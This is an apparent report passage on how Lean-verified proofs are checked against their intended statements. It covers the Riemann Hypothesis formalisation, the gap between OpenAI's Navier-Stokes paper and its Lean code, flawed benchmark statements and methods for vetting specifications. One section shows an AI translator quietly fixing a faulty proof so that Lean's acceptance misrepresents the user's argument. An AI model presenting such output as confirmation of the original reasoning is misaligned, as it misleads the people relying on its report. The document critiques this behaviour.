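A theorem whose name and text look right may still state something else. Lean users can define their own notation, so a library could make "RiemannHypothesis" refer to an easier claim while the file still showed the expected line at the top. Jason Rute and others had discussed this problem on the Lean community's forum in May 2025. Rute (2025) wanted failures of a tool for comparing theorems with reference statements to be treated as seriously as bugs in the kernel.

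One such tool is Comparator, which the Lean manual calls the gold standard. It works as follows:

1. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, without using anything from the proof's author.
2. Comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox and exports it.
3. Outside the sandbox, it replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel.
4. It checks that the theorem proved is the same as the statement in the separate file.

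For Alpöge's proof, the community wrote a file that stated the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. They then compared its statement with his theorem using Comparator and a second, independent tool from the con-leche checker. Both comparisons showed that the statements were identical.

A proof can also have the right statement but assume too much. Anyone may add an axiom to a Lean file, including one that simply asserts the Riemann Hypothesis, after which the proof takes one line. In the notation used for programs, this would make A so strong that the claim is worthless. Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, and an unfinished proof appears in this list as an axiom too. Sutherland's checks found only the three standard ones, which nearly all of Mathlib relies on:

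- Two statements that imply each other are equal (propositional extensionality).
- From any collection known to have a member, one can pick a member (choice).
- When one groups objects by a relation, related objects end up in the same group (soundness of quotients).

None of these concerns the zeta function. A text search also found no "sorry", new axioms, or shortcuts that bypass the kernel.

The volunteers then used the theorem to derive another. Robin's inequality concerns σ(n), the sum of all the divisors of n. It says that

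σ(n) < eᵞ · n · ln(ln n) for every whole number n > 5040

with the same γ as before. At 5,040 itself the inequality fails, because the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right-hand side is only about 19,237. At 10,080 it holds, with 39,312 against about 39,877. Mathematicians have long known that the inequality is true for all larger numbers exactly if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. By combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation, the volunteers obtained the inequality in Lean.

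This is good evidence that the formal statement is as strong as the Riemann Hypothesis. If a flaw in the definition had made the statement vacuous, nobody could have derived a difficult result about divisors from it. The inequality also involves only whole numbers and ordinary logarithms, so its statement is much less likely to depend on junk values.

### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had shown that such flaws exist. The concern was greater than usual here because, according to Maier, some of the code used proof-writing commands that skip Lean's ordinary front-end checks, which left the kernel as the only safeguard for those parts.

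The community therefore ran other kernels as well. They used the exported file, which contains only data, so any malicious code in the original files had no chance to interfere. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese summary of Sutherland's log, and Maier's account together give this picture for 22 November:

| Checker | What sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The one that Lean users rely on every day | Accepted every module; run on the complete export unfinished |
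| nanoda | Written in Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the export in just over three minutes |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the export |

The first row doesn't quite fit the previous day's joint statement, in which the communities listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), also describes the official kernel's run as unfinished on 22 November. Comparator hadn't finished the kernel stages of its run on the main proof either, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. The communities thus seem to have announced their certification slightly before the last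 check they cited had finished.

It probably makes no difference to the result. The official kernel had accepted each module separately, four other kernels had accepted the proof, and none had rejected any part of it. Comparator had also finished a full run on Robin's inequality. If that run included the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as Maier's description suggests, the main run had little left to check. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

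### Checkers with proofs of their own

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another written by a different programmer in a different language. Checking a proof with several such kernels therefore protects against programming errors, but not against a flaw in the logic they all implement. If Lean's rules allowed someone to derive a contradiction, and hence any theorem, every correctly written kernel would accept the derivation.

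People had proved that an earlier version of Lean's logic was sound. But *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about the checker of that name, notes that Lean 4 has additional features that change the theory considerably, so the older proof no longer applies directly. Unlike nanoda, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. Set theory is the usual foundation of mathematics, so the theorem connects acceptance by con-leche with what mathematicians ordinarily mean by "true".

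The trusted base still includes several things, among them set theory, since no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lean's full logic is somewhat stronger than the standard axioms, and proving it sound requires further axioms about very large infinite sets. Most mathematicians regard these further axioms as harmless, and a contradiction in the standard axioms would undermine far more than this proof.

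Another program has to check the soundness proofs, which also have their own specifications. Someone has to read the formal version of "cannot accept a false proof" and confirm that it means this. Sutherland also ran compiled code on a physical machine, where a compiler bug or hardware fault could still produce a wrong answer. That would matter here only if similar failures had occurred in several unrelated programs and had all favoured the same theorem.

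Together, the four answers give the full result: five kernels have checked a proof, assuming Lean's three standard axioms, that every zero of the zeta function as Mathlib defines it is a negative even integer or has real part 1/2. Few verification claims are this well supported on every point.

### Understanding the argument

The certification doesn't include an explanation of why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge says in his note that he is presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he concedes that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". He relied on a machine-written summary for those parts and referred doubters to the Lean code.

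His outline starts from a method Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved an analogous hypothesis in a simpler setting by constructing polynomials that vanish to a high order at the points he wanted to count. Vanishing to a high order has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. According to the note, the substitute is a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, whose length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes being studied. Specialists can tell from the outline roughly where the argument comes from, but not how it works.

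Alpöge said that a machine-generated written version was more than 250,000 pages long and that he had withheld it because it was unreadable. The figure may be unreliable, since International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it. He hopes to simplify the argument and write it up properly, and Rubinstein has released a draft that explains some of the methods.

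Nearly everyone believed this theorem before it had gone through the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, told *The New York Times* he was 98 or 99% certain. He also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof had come from AI. Mathematicians still have to go through that process to understand the theorem, but no longer to establish it, because the kernels have checked the proof.

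### Claude's share

A Lean proof doesn't show who came up with which ideas, and this one has no comments. Our knowledge of Claude's part comes from Alpöge's note, where he writes that he chose the direction and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

Summaries of the note differ on how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. In Maier's version, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating Stepanov's method with a chain of theta lifts. In the *Hindustan Times* version, Alpöge found the chain himself and Claude worked out how long it had to be. These accounts would lead to different conclusions about what the model can do alone, and Lean's kernel can't show which is correct because it checks only the proof.

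Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders could not repeat the work with the same model. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he posted the note a day after the company's stock-market debut. He says the cynical interpretation of that timing is false. These facts are a reason to want independent evidence about how the proof came about, but they give no reason to doubt the theorem, because the kernels' check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

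### The wider conjectures

Alpöge's library has five main theorems. One is the Riemann Hypothesis, and the other four are versions of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble zeta but give some terms a different weight or leave them out. A simple one is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which helps mathematicians compare how many primes leave a remainder of 1 and how many a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The generalised theorems cover all functions of this type. The communities' formal certification mentions only the Riemann Hypothesis, while the checks in Sutherland's log cover all five theorems.

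Mathematicians also use the name Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for statements about much larger families of functions, and the library does not prove those. Results that assume the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions are now unconditional. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Emil Artin's conjecture about remainders of powers is still conditional, because it needs the hypothesis for another family, the Dedekind zeta functions. Readers who see only a headline that "the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" has been proved can't tell which of these results they may use.

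### The Clay Institute

The Riemann Hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed it as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under its rules, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

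In early December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided what to do. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," he said, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He had earlier described the announcement as "of historic significance" and said that understanding the proof would take time.

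One open question for the institute is who deserves the credit when an AI system supplies much of an argument, which the Lean checks were not meant to answer. Alpöge has also not yet written a paper, and has only posted the code on his own website. Unless the institute counts that as publication or changes its rules, the two-year wait after publication has not started, and the institute cannot consider a prize before December 2028.

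## Lean-checked results that differ from the problem or the paper

Alpöge released no paper with his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so nobody could check the Lean code against one. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had released both a paper and a Lean proof of a result on the Navier-Stokes equations. Mathematicians generally accept that the theorem is true, but it settles a version of the problem that most specialists care less about, and the Lean proof differs from the paper in places.

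### Four versions of one problem

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν Δu − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, and the second means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

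The Clay Institute offers a million dollars for this problem, as it does for the Riemann Hypothesis. In the official description from 2000, Charles Fefferman listed four statements and allowed a solver to prove any one of them:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | infinite | none | Every smooth start leads to a motion that stays smooth forever |
| B | periodic | none | The same |
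| C | infinite | any smooth force that fades with distance and time | For some start and force, no smooth motion lasts forever |
| D | periodic | any smooth periodic force that fades with time | The same |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. OpenAI had suggested A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

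A and C may both be true. A breakdown without any force would make A false and C true with f = 0, but a breakdown that needs a force proves C and leaves A open. OpenAI's example needs the force, because the fluid starts at rest and would stay at rest without it.

Most specialists had the unforced case in mind. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre says in Howlett (2026), *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the unforced problem. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach that uses a force, defends it by pointing out that all known fluids are under some outside force. But OpenAI's proof needs a force constructed for the purpose, and Howlett reports that nothing like it could occur in nature.

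OpenAI was open about all of this. Its announcement named C and D and said it would not claim the prize. Fefferman's description was also 26 years old, experts had read it many times, and OpenAI had no part in writing it. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis had similar advantages. These advantages did not prevent a mismatch with what people wanted to know in this case, because Fefferman had offered four statements and most researchers were interested in only two of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also points out that most people who speak of "the Navier-Stokes problem" mean the versions without a force.

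### What the Lean theorem has to include

The introduction to OpenAI's Lean repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* gives the theorem for infinite space in words: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever.

This summary leaves out C's condition that the initial motion and the force must fade quickly at great distances. Without it, the claim would be easy to prove. For example, a force that swirls the fluid around an axis and gets stronger with distance from it would immediately give the fluid infinite energy. No solution with bounded energy could then exist, but nobody would have learned anything about how fluids break down. The introduction identifies the theorem with statement C, and Howlett reports that the result unambiguously meets the official formulation, so OpenAI has probably just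 shortened the description. But anyone who relies on the theorem should read the Lean statement and its definitions instead of a summary.

In January 2026 Tomas Skrivan had already looked at a formal version of this problem, in a public collection of Millennium Prize problems in Lean, and thought it was wrong. One of his objections was that the time T in its definition of a solution is a real number. Every real number is finite, whereas the problem asks about solutions that last forever.

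A few days earlier, Rute had called for agreed files that state open problems in Lean, so that everyone who claims a solution has to prove the same statement. He warned that such a file could contain a mistake. OpenAI's repository includes instructions for checking the proof with Comparator, the tool that compares a theorem with a separately written statement. If OpenAI also wrote that statement, other people still have to check that it expresses the problem correctly, because Comparator can only confirm that the theorem matches it.

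### Where the Lean proof and the paper differ

Scientific American reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's proof had been certified in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness". This is a fair description of the theorem, but OpenAI's 166-page paper is a separate document, which Lean can't check. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two. Their paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), describes two places where the Lean code proves something different from the corresponding passage in OpenAI's paper.

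One is Lemma 8.6, about recovering a function from its rate of change in a single direction. Let F be a smooth periodic function of two variables whose average is zero, and let N⁻¹F be the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. The paper bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m by those of F up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem needs the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

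The reason is a small difference in method. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Adding up all the waves then gives at most a constant times

Σ |k|ᵐ⁺¹ / |k|ᵐ⁺⁴ = Σ 1/|k|³

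This sum is finite because the number of pairs at distance about r from zero grows only in proportion to r. The Lean proof uses a sum with |k|⁴ in place of |k|³, which requires one more derivative.

The Lean version is weaker, since a function can have small derivatives up to order m + 4 and a very large one of higher order. This does not affect the final theorem, because the functions in question have derivatives of every order and Lean has checked that the weaker bound is enough for the rest of the Lean proof. The paper's argument for the stronger bound is short and looks correct, but Lean has not checked it.

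The other mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions must be equal. To prove this, one has to show that the pressure has little effect near the edge of a large ball of radius R. Let B measure how large the difference between the two velocities is in that region, and A how sharply that difference varies. The two bounds, with C for a constant that need not be the same in both, are

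paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree after multiplying out the 1/R, but the others differ, and A doesn't appear in the paper's bound. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators together with an inequality that involves a derivative, which is how A enters. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare and that one can't recover the paper's bound from the Lean version. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

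The researchers say that the Lean proof does not show the paper to be right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They had asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these passages, and they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports in *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* that the mismatch came to light only after two weeks of detailed examination, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. The researchers suspect there are more mismatches, but two examples can't show how much of the paper lacks a matching Lean proof.

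OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, so the two sides agree on the theorem. OpenAI's explanation also supports the study's main conclusion, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them. According to its description, the repository contains formalisations of the "results presented in" the papers. That is accurate for the main theorems but not for Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper.

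The difference matters to people who want to learn from the proof, because they have to read the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper "is not written for humans". Readers who struggle with a step might assume that Lean has checked it and that the fault is their own. If they use a lemma from the paper in another proof, it may be a version that no machine has checked.

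### How a translation can repair a proof

Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example how such mismatches arise. They gave a chatbot the true statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

along with a faulty proof, which factorises the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are never negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

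The chatbot was useful for checking whether the inequality is true, but not whether the user's proof was right. An agent that has to produce code Lean accepts will revise its work until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process compares the reasoning with the original proof, and if the original contains an error, the agent has to depart from it to succeed. OpenAI's Lean proof came from a process of this general kind. An internal model found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising it.

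The researchers also argue that no AI can translate all mathematical text faithfully, because the task is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Suppose an author takes a polynomial equation that contains n, defines n₀ as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, then n₀ and r do not exist, and the remark has no meaning. This is easy to see for x + y − n = 0, which always has the solution x = n, y = 0. But no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether n₀ exists.

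Lean accepts the remark anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, a junk value like the one for ζ(1). This makes n₀ equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the proof succeeds.

This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it gives no estimate of how often real translations are wrong. Likewise, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, yet people still verify particular programs. A careful translator could also add "assume that n₀ exists" as an explicit condition, so that readers can see what the author took for granted.

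### An Erdős problem with missing conditions

A formal statement can also match the published wording of a problem and still be much easier than the intended problem. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and people have written many of them in Lean as targets for AI systems. In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a Lean version of number 124 on a widely used list of his problems.

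Choose some different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each number and try to write other numbers as sums of entries from the list, using each entry at most once. There are two versions of the problem:

- In the version Aristotle proved, the list includes the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. The claim is that one can write every sufficiently large number in this way.
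- In the version that Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, one first picks a k of at least 1 and lists only the kth and higher powers. The chosen numbers must also have no common factor. The claim is the same.

The first version has a short proof. Sort the list, and let x be any entry. Take one of the chosen numbers, d, and let dᵐ be its first power that does not come before x, so that dᵐ ≥ x. The powers of d that do come before x add up to

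1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Summing this over all the chosen numbers and using the condition at the start shows that the entries before x add up to at least x − 1. If their total is T, then x ≤ T + 1. If the earlier entries have sums equal to every number from 0 to T, then including x gives every number up to T + x. The list starts with 1, so this argument covers every positive whole number, not just the large ones.

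Without the ones, the argument fails. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, it shows only that the entries before x add up to at least x − 4, which can leave gaps. The numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 cannot be formed, and the question is whether the gaps eventually stop. The condition on common factors also becomes necessary, because sums of powers of even numbers are always even. Erdős and his colleagues proved the claim for 3, 4 and 7 but left the general case as a conjecture.

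Erdős had left out the extra conditions when he restated the problem in later papers, and the formal version followed that wording. It isn't clear which version he meant to ask in those papers. The translation into Lean was therefore defensible and the proof was valid, but the 1996 conjecture remained open. Aristotle's success was still useful because it led people to notice that the two versions were different.

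### Errors in benchmarks of formal statements

Other errors are plain slips. In February 2022 OpenAI published a blog post about a system that proved competition problems in Lean. One of its examples concerned two functions, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different numbers. A reader noticed that the formal version had f where it should have had g, and so assumed both

f(x) = ax + b and f(x) = bx + a, for every x

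At x = 0 this gives b = a, which contradicts the assumption that a and b differ, so any conclusion follows from the assumptions. Stanislas Polu, who worked on the system, agreed that the statement was "much easier than the original one" but said the proof remained valid for it. He added that student contractors had written the formal statements and that this was not the first such mistake.

miniF2F, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, has 488 school and olympiad problems with formal statements. In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reviewed its Lean version, found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements for more than half of the problems, and published a corrected edition. Sosso and colleagues found a similar proportion in the CLEVER benchmark, although the two reviews counted different things. Not every discrepancy in miniF2F makes a problem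 easier, and some are only simplifications. Researchers had already used miniF2F for years to compare AI systems, so wide use doesn't ensure that anyone has compared each formal statement with its source.

### Labels on whole collections

Checking the translation gets harder when a company announces that it has formalised an entire library. In spring 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the real figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the book on algebraic geometry, about 60% of which Meta had counted as proved. The proved results appeared to be exactly those already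 in Mathlib, and the system had failed on everything else.

These forum comments cover only two of the 26 books and are not a systematic audit, but they show that a declaration can compile without faithfully stating what the textbook states. Meta's project did check whether the translations were faithful, but other AI models did most of the checking.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, on 372 problems or groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three after finding that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry.

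The three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no Lean proofs of their main theorems, because with such proofs the theorems would still be established and OpenAI could have repaired the written arguments instead of withdrawing the manuscripts. Alex Townsend of Cornell University, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

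OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Infobae, it repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated a citation. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, repairing the manuscript's argument doesn't affect the certified theorem. A corrected claim or a new hypothesis is more serious, because somebody has to check whether the Lean theorem still matches the manuscript. If the claim was never part of the Lean theorem, the Lean proof gave no reason to believe it.

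The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised are about 2% of the total, but hardly anyone had had time to read the rest, so this is not an error rate. The 42% is an average over many fields. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory; seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without Lean proofs might contain errors, which is more informative than a single label for the whole release.

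AxiomMath's claim to have verified the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, involves a far larger comparison between the original and the formal version. The original has 7,654 pages and the formal version about 16 million lines, or roughly 2,090 lines per page. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the kernel checks those, but someone still has to compare thousands of definitions and statements with the original. To judge the claim, readers need to know who did this and how.

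People could compare a random sample of the statements. If 1% were unfaithful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample would be fairly good evidence of a lower error rate. But this calculation doesn't account for how many statements a single wrong definition can affect. If the definition of a basic object such as a scheme were wrong, every theorem about schemes would be about something else, even if each one looked right.

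## How a specification is vetted

No kernel or verifier checks whether a specification states the right requirements. People can look for mistakes in a specification in at least seven ways, and each can find some that the others miss.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and somebody writes this specification:

S₁: the result is at least as large as every entry

On a machine with 32-bit integers, a program that always returns 2,147,483,647 satisfies S₁. With mathematical integers, no constant works for every list, but a program can satisfy S₁ by returning the sum of the entries' absolute values.

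| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | The specification and the informal request | Objections or approval | Requirements that the reader also forgets |
| Examples | Inputs and outputs labelled right or wrong | Examples on which the specification gives the wrong verdict | Cases that no example covers |
| Mutation testing | The specification, working code and an automatic verifier | Altered programs that still satisfy the specification | Mistakes that the code and the specification share |
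| Proving consequences | The specification and statements that ought to follow from it | Proofs, counterexamples or neither | Consequences that nobody thought of |
| Checks for satisfiability and vacuity | The specification and its assumptions | A case that meets them, or a proof that none exists | Specifications that are too weak |
| Comparing specifications | Two specifications for the same task | A proof that they agree, or a case where they differ | Mistakes that both contain |
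| A language model as judge | The specification and the informal request | A verdict with reasons | Subtle errors, and requests that the model misreads |

### Expert reading

One way to vet a specification is to read it and look for the simplest program that would satisfy it. For S₁, a reader will soon think of a program that always returns the same value. Number theorists who read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis corrected it while nothing depended on it. But reading missed many errors in the CLEVER benchmark, where about half of the reference specifications were wrong.

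Experts don't always agree when they judge a specification. In *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students, each with seven years of Java experience, rated 100 specifications of Java methods. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.93 on whether a specification was complete, but only 0.75 on whether it was adequate overall. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

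### Examples to accept and examples to reject

For the list (3, 1, 3), the right result is 3. S₁ correctly accepts 3 and rejects 2, so these two examples reveal no fault. But it also accepts 7, which shows that it is too weak. Examples of correct behaviour can never reveal this fault, because a specification that is merely too weak accepts all of them.

Preconditions also need both kinds of example, since they should admit valid inputs and exclude invalid ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that language models wrote in Verus for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Competitors there can submit "hacks", inputs meant to break someone else's solution. If a hack works, the broken program's answer becomes an example of a wrong output. If Codeforces rejects a hack as invalid, the hack becomes an example of an input that the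 precondition should exclude. On average, each problem had 158 examples that the specification should accept and 76 that it should reject.

A Verus specification is a logical formula that computers can't normally run. The researchers extended a feature that translates such formulas into Rust, so they could run a specification on an example whenever an automatic proof was inconclusive. Each model could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on a problem.

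| Model | Right on all examples to accept | Right on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored almost 19 points higher without the examples that a correct specification should reject. Among 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, it could solve 153 as ordinary Python programming tasks, so a model that can write a correct program may still fail to specify it.

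Using more examples revealed more faults at first, and then the gains levelled off. Further examples of the same kind would therefore add little, but many faults might remain that other kinds of example would reveal.

A precondition that admits invalid inputs makes the proof harder, because the program has to handle more cases. One that excludes valid inputs weakens the claim, and nothing in the proof reveals it. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose postcondition gave the right verdict on every example but whose precondition admitted none of the required inputs, so proving a program against it would not show that the program handles any of those inputs correctly.

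Programs can also generate examples. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that random testing of published benchmarks found 16 CLEVER problems whose postconditions were too weak. Sosso and colleagues found 80 faulty references in CLEVER, so random testing probably missed many, although the two teams did not look for exactly the same faults.

Misu and colleagues create wrong outputs by altering correct ones. For a whole number, they add or subtract 1 or 2, or replace the number with 0. For the list (3, 1, 3), where the correct output is 3, this gives 4, 5, 2, 1 and 0. S₁ accepts 4 and 5 and rejects the other three. A specification that only requires the result to be an entry of the list rejects four of the five. The researchers usually required a specification to reject at least three quarters of the wrong outputs. On this list S₁ would fail, while the other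 specification would pass even though it lets a program return any entry.

They applied this test to about 14,900 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had already accepted. Most came from language models and the rest from two older tools. Nearly 23% had no postcondition at all. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. These scores are a rough guide, since they matched the two students' judgment of adequacy for only 67 of 100 specifications.

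The scores also work as feedback. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex could see them while writing, the share of tasks on which it met the standard rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Both comparisons used examples Codex had not seen. The researchers' own agent, VeriAct, improved by only three to six percentage points, which could be chance.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to working code and checks whether the changed code still satisfies the specification. For example, the original code might set m to the first entry of a list, go through the list replacing m with any entry x for which x > m, and return m.

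| Change to the program | Effect | Does S₁ accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start with m = 0 instead of the first entry | Returns 0 if all entries are negative | yes |
| Replace x > m with x < m | Returns the smallest entry | no |
| Replace x > m with x ≥ m | None | yes |

The first change exposes the fault in S₁ and is a mistake that programmers really make. The third change is a false alarm because the altered program always returns the same result as the original.

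A tool can't determine by itself whether a gap in a specification is a mistake, since authors often leave details open on purpose. *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2023) used the project's ordinary tests to help decide. If an altered program satisfies the specification but fails a test, the specification omits something the tests require. In the example above, the program would fail a test that checks for −2 on the list (−5, −2) after the first change. If the altered program passes every test, a person has to review it.

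Ji's tool, FAST, found 404 places to alter in the Diem Payment Network, a payment system with about 2,000 lines of core code. Sixteen altered versions still satisfied the specification, and 13 of them revealed real omissions, which the specification now covers. One serious omission allowed a version that no longer increased an account's transaction counter, which prevents attackers from resubmitting an old payment. Eight of the 16 versions failed a test, four of them only after the project had added new test infrastructure. At least five of the 13 omissions therefore came from versions that passed every test, and a person had to recognise them as omissions. Of the three false alarms, one version behaved exactly like the original, and the other two differed in ways the specification deliberately allowed.

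The second subject was s2n-tls, Amazon's software for encrypting internet connections, which had 6,772 places to alter. Trying every combination was impossible, so FAST kept building on changes that brought the program closer to passing verification. In 72 hours it found 348 altered versions that passed. Ji examined 22 of them, giving priority to those that failed tests, and 21 revealed gaps. Because of this selection, the proportion is weak evidence about the other 326. Building on earlier changes seems to have contributed little, since 327 of the 348 versions had a single change that passed at the first attempt.

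FAST requires a verifier that works without human help, which excludes most proofs in Lean or Isabelle. Even automatic verifiers usually need hints about loops, and an altered loop may no longer fit its hint. The verifier then rejects the altered program even though it satisfies the specification, so the gap in the specification goes undetected.

The same weakness affects benchmarks that score a specification by how many altered programs fail verification. Misu and colleagues examined one such score for 55 specifications and found that only 27% of the failures occurred because the postcondition ruled out the altered program's behavior, while the rest were time-outs or unrelated errors. Nevertheless, the score agreed better with the students' ratings of completeness than the researchers' own measure did.

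### Proving consequences

People can also check a specification by trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it. A useful one for S₁ is that each list has at most one acceptable result. This is false, because S₁ accepts both 3 and 4 for (3, 1, 3). Nobody needs to know the right answer to find this out. The volunteers who derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann Hypothesis used the same method, and their proof succeeded.

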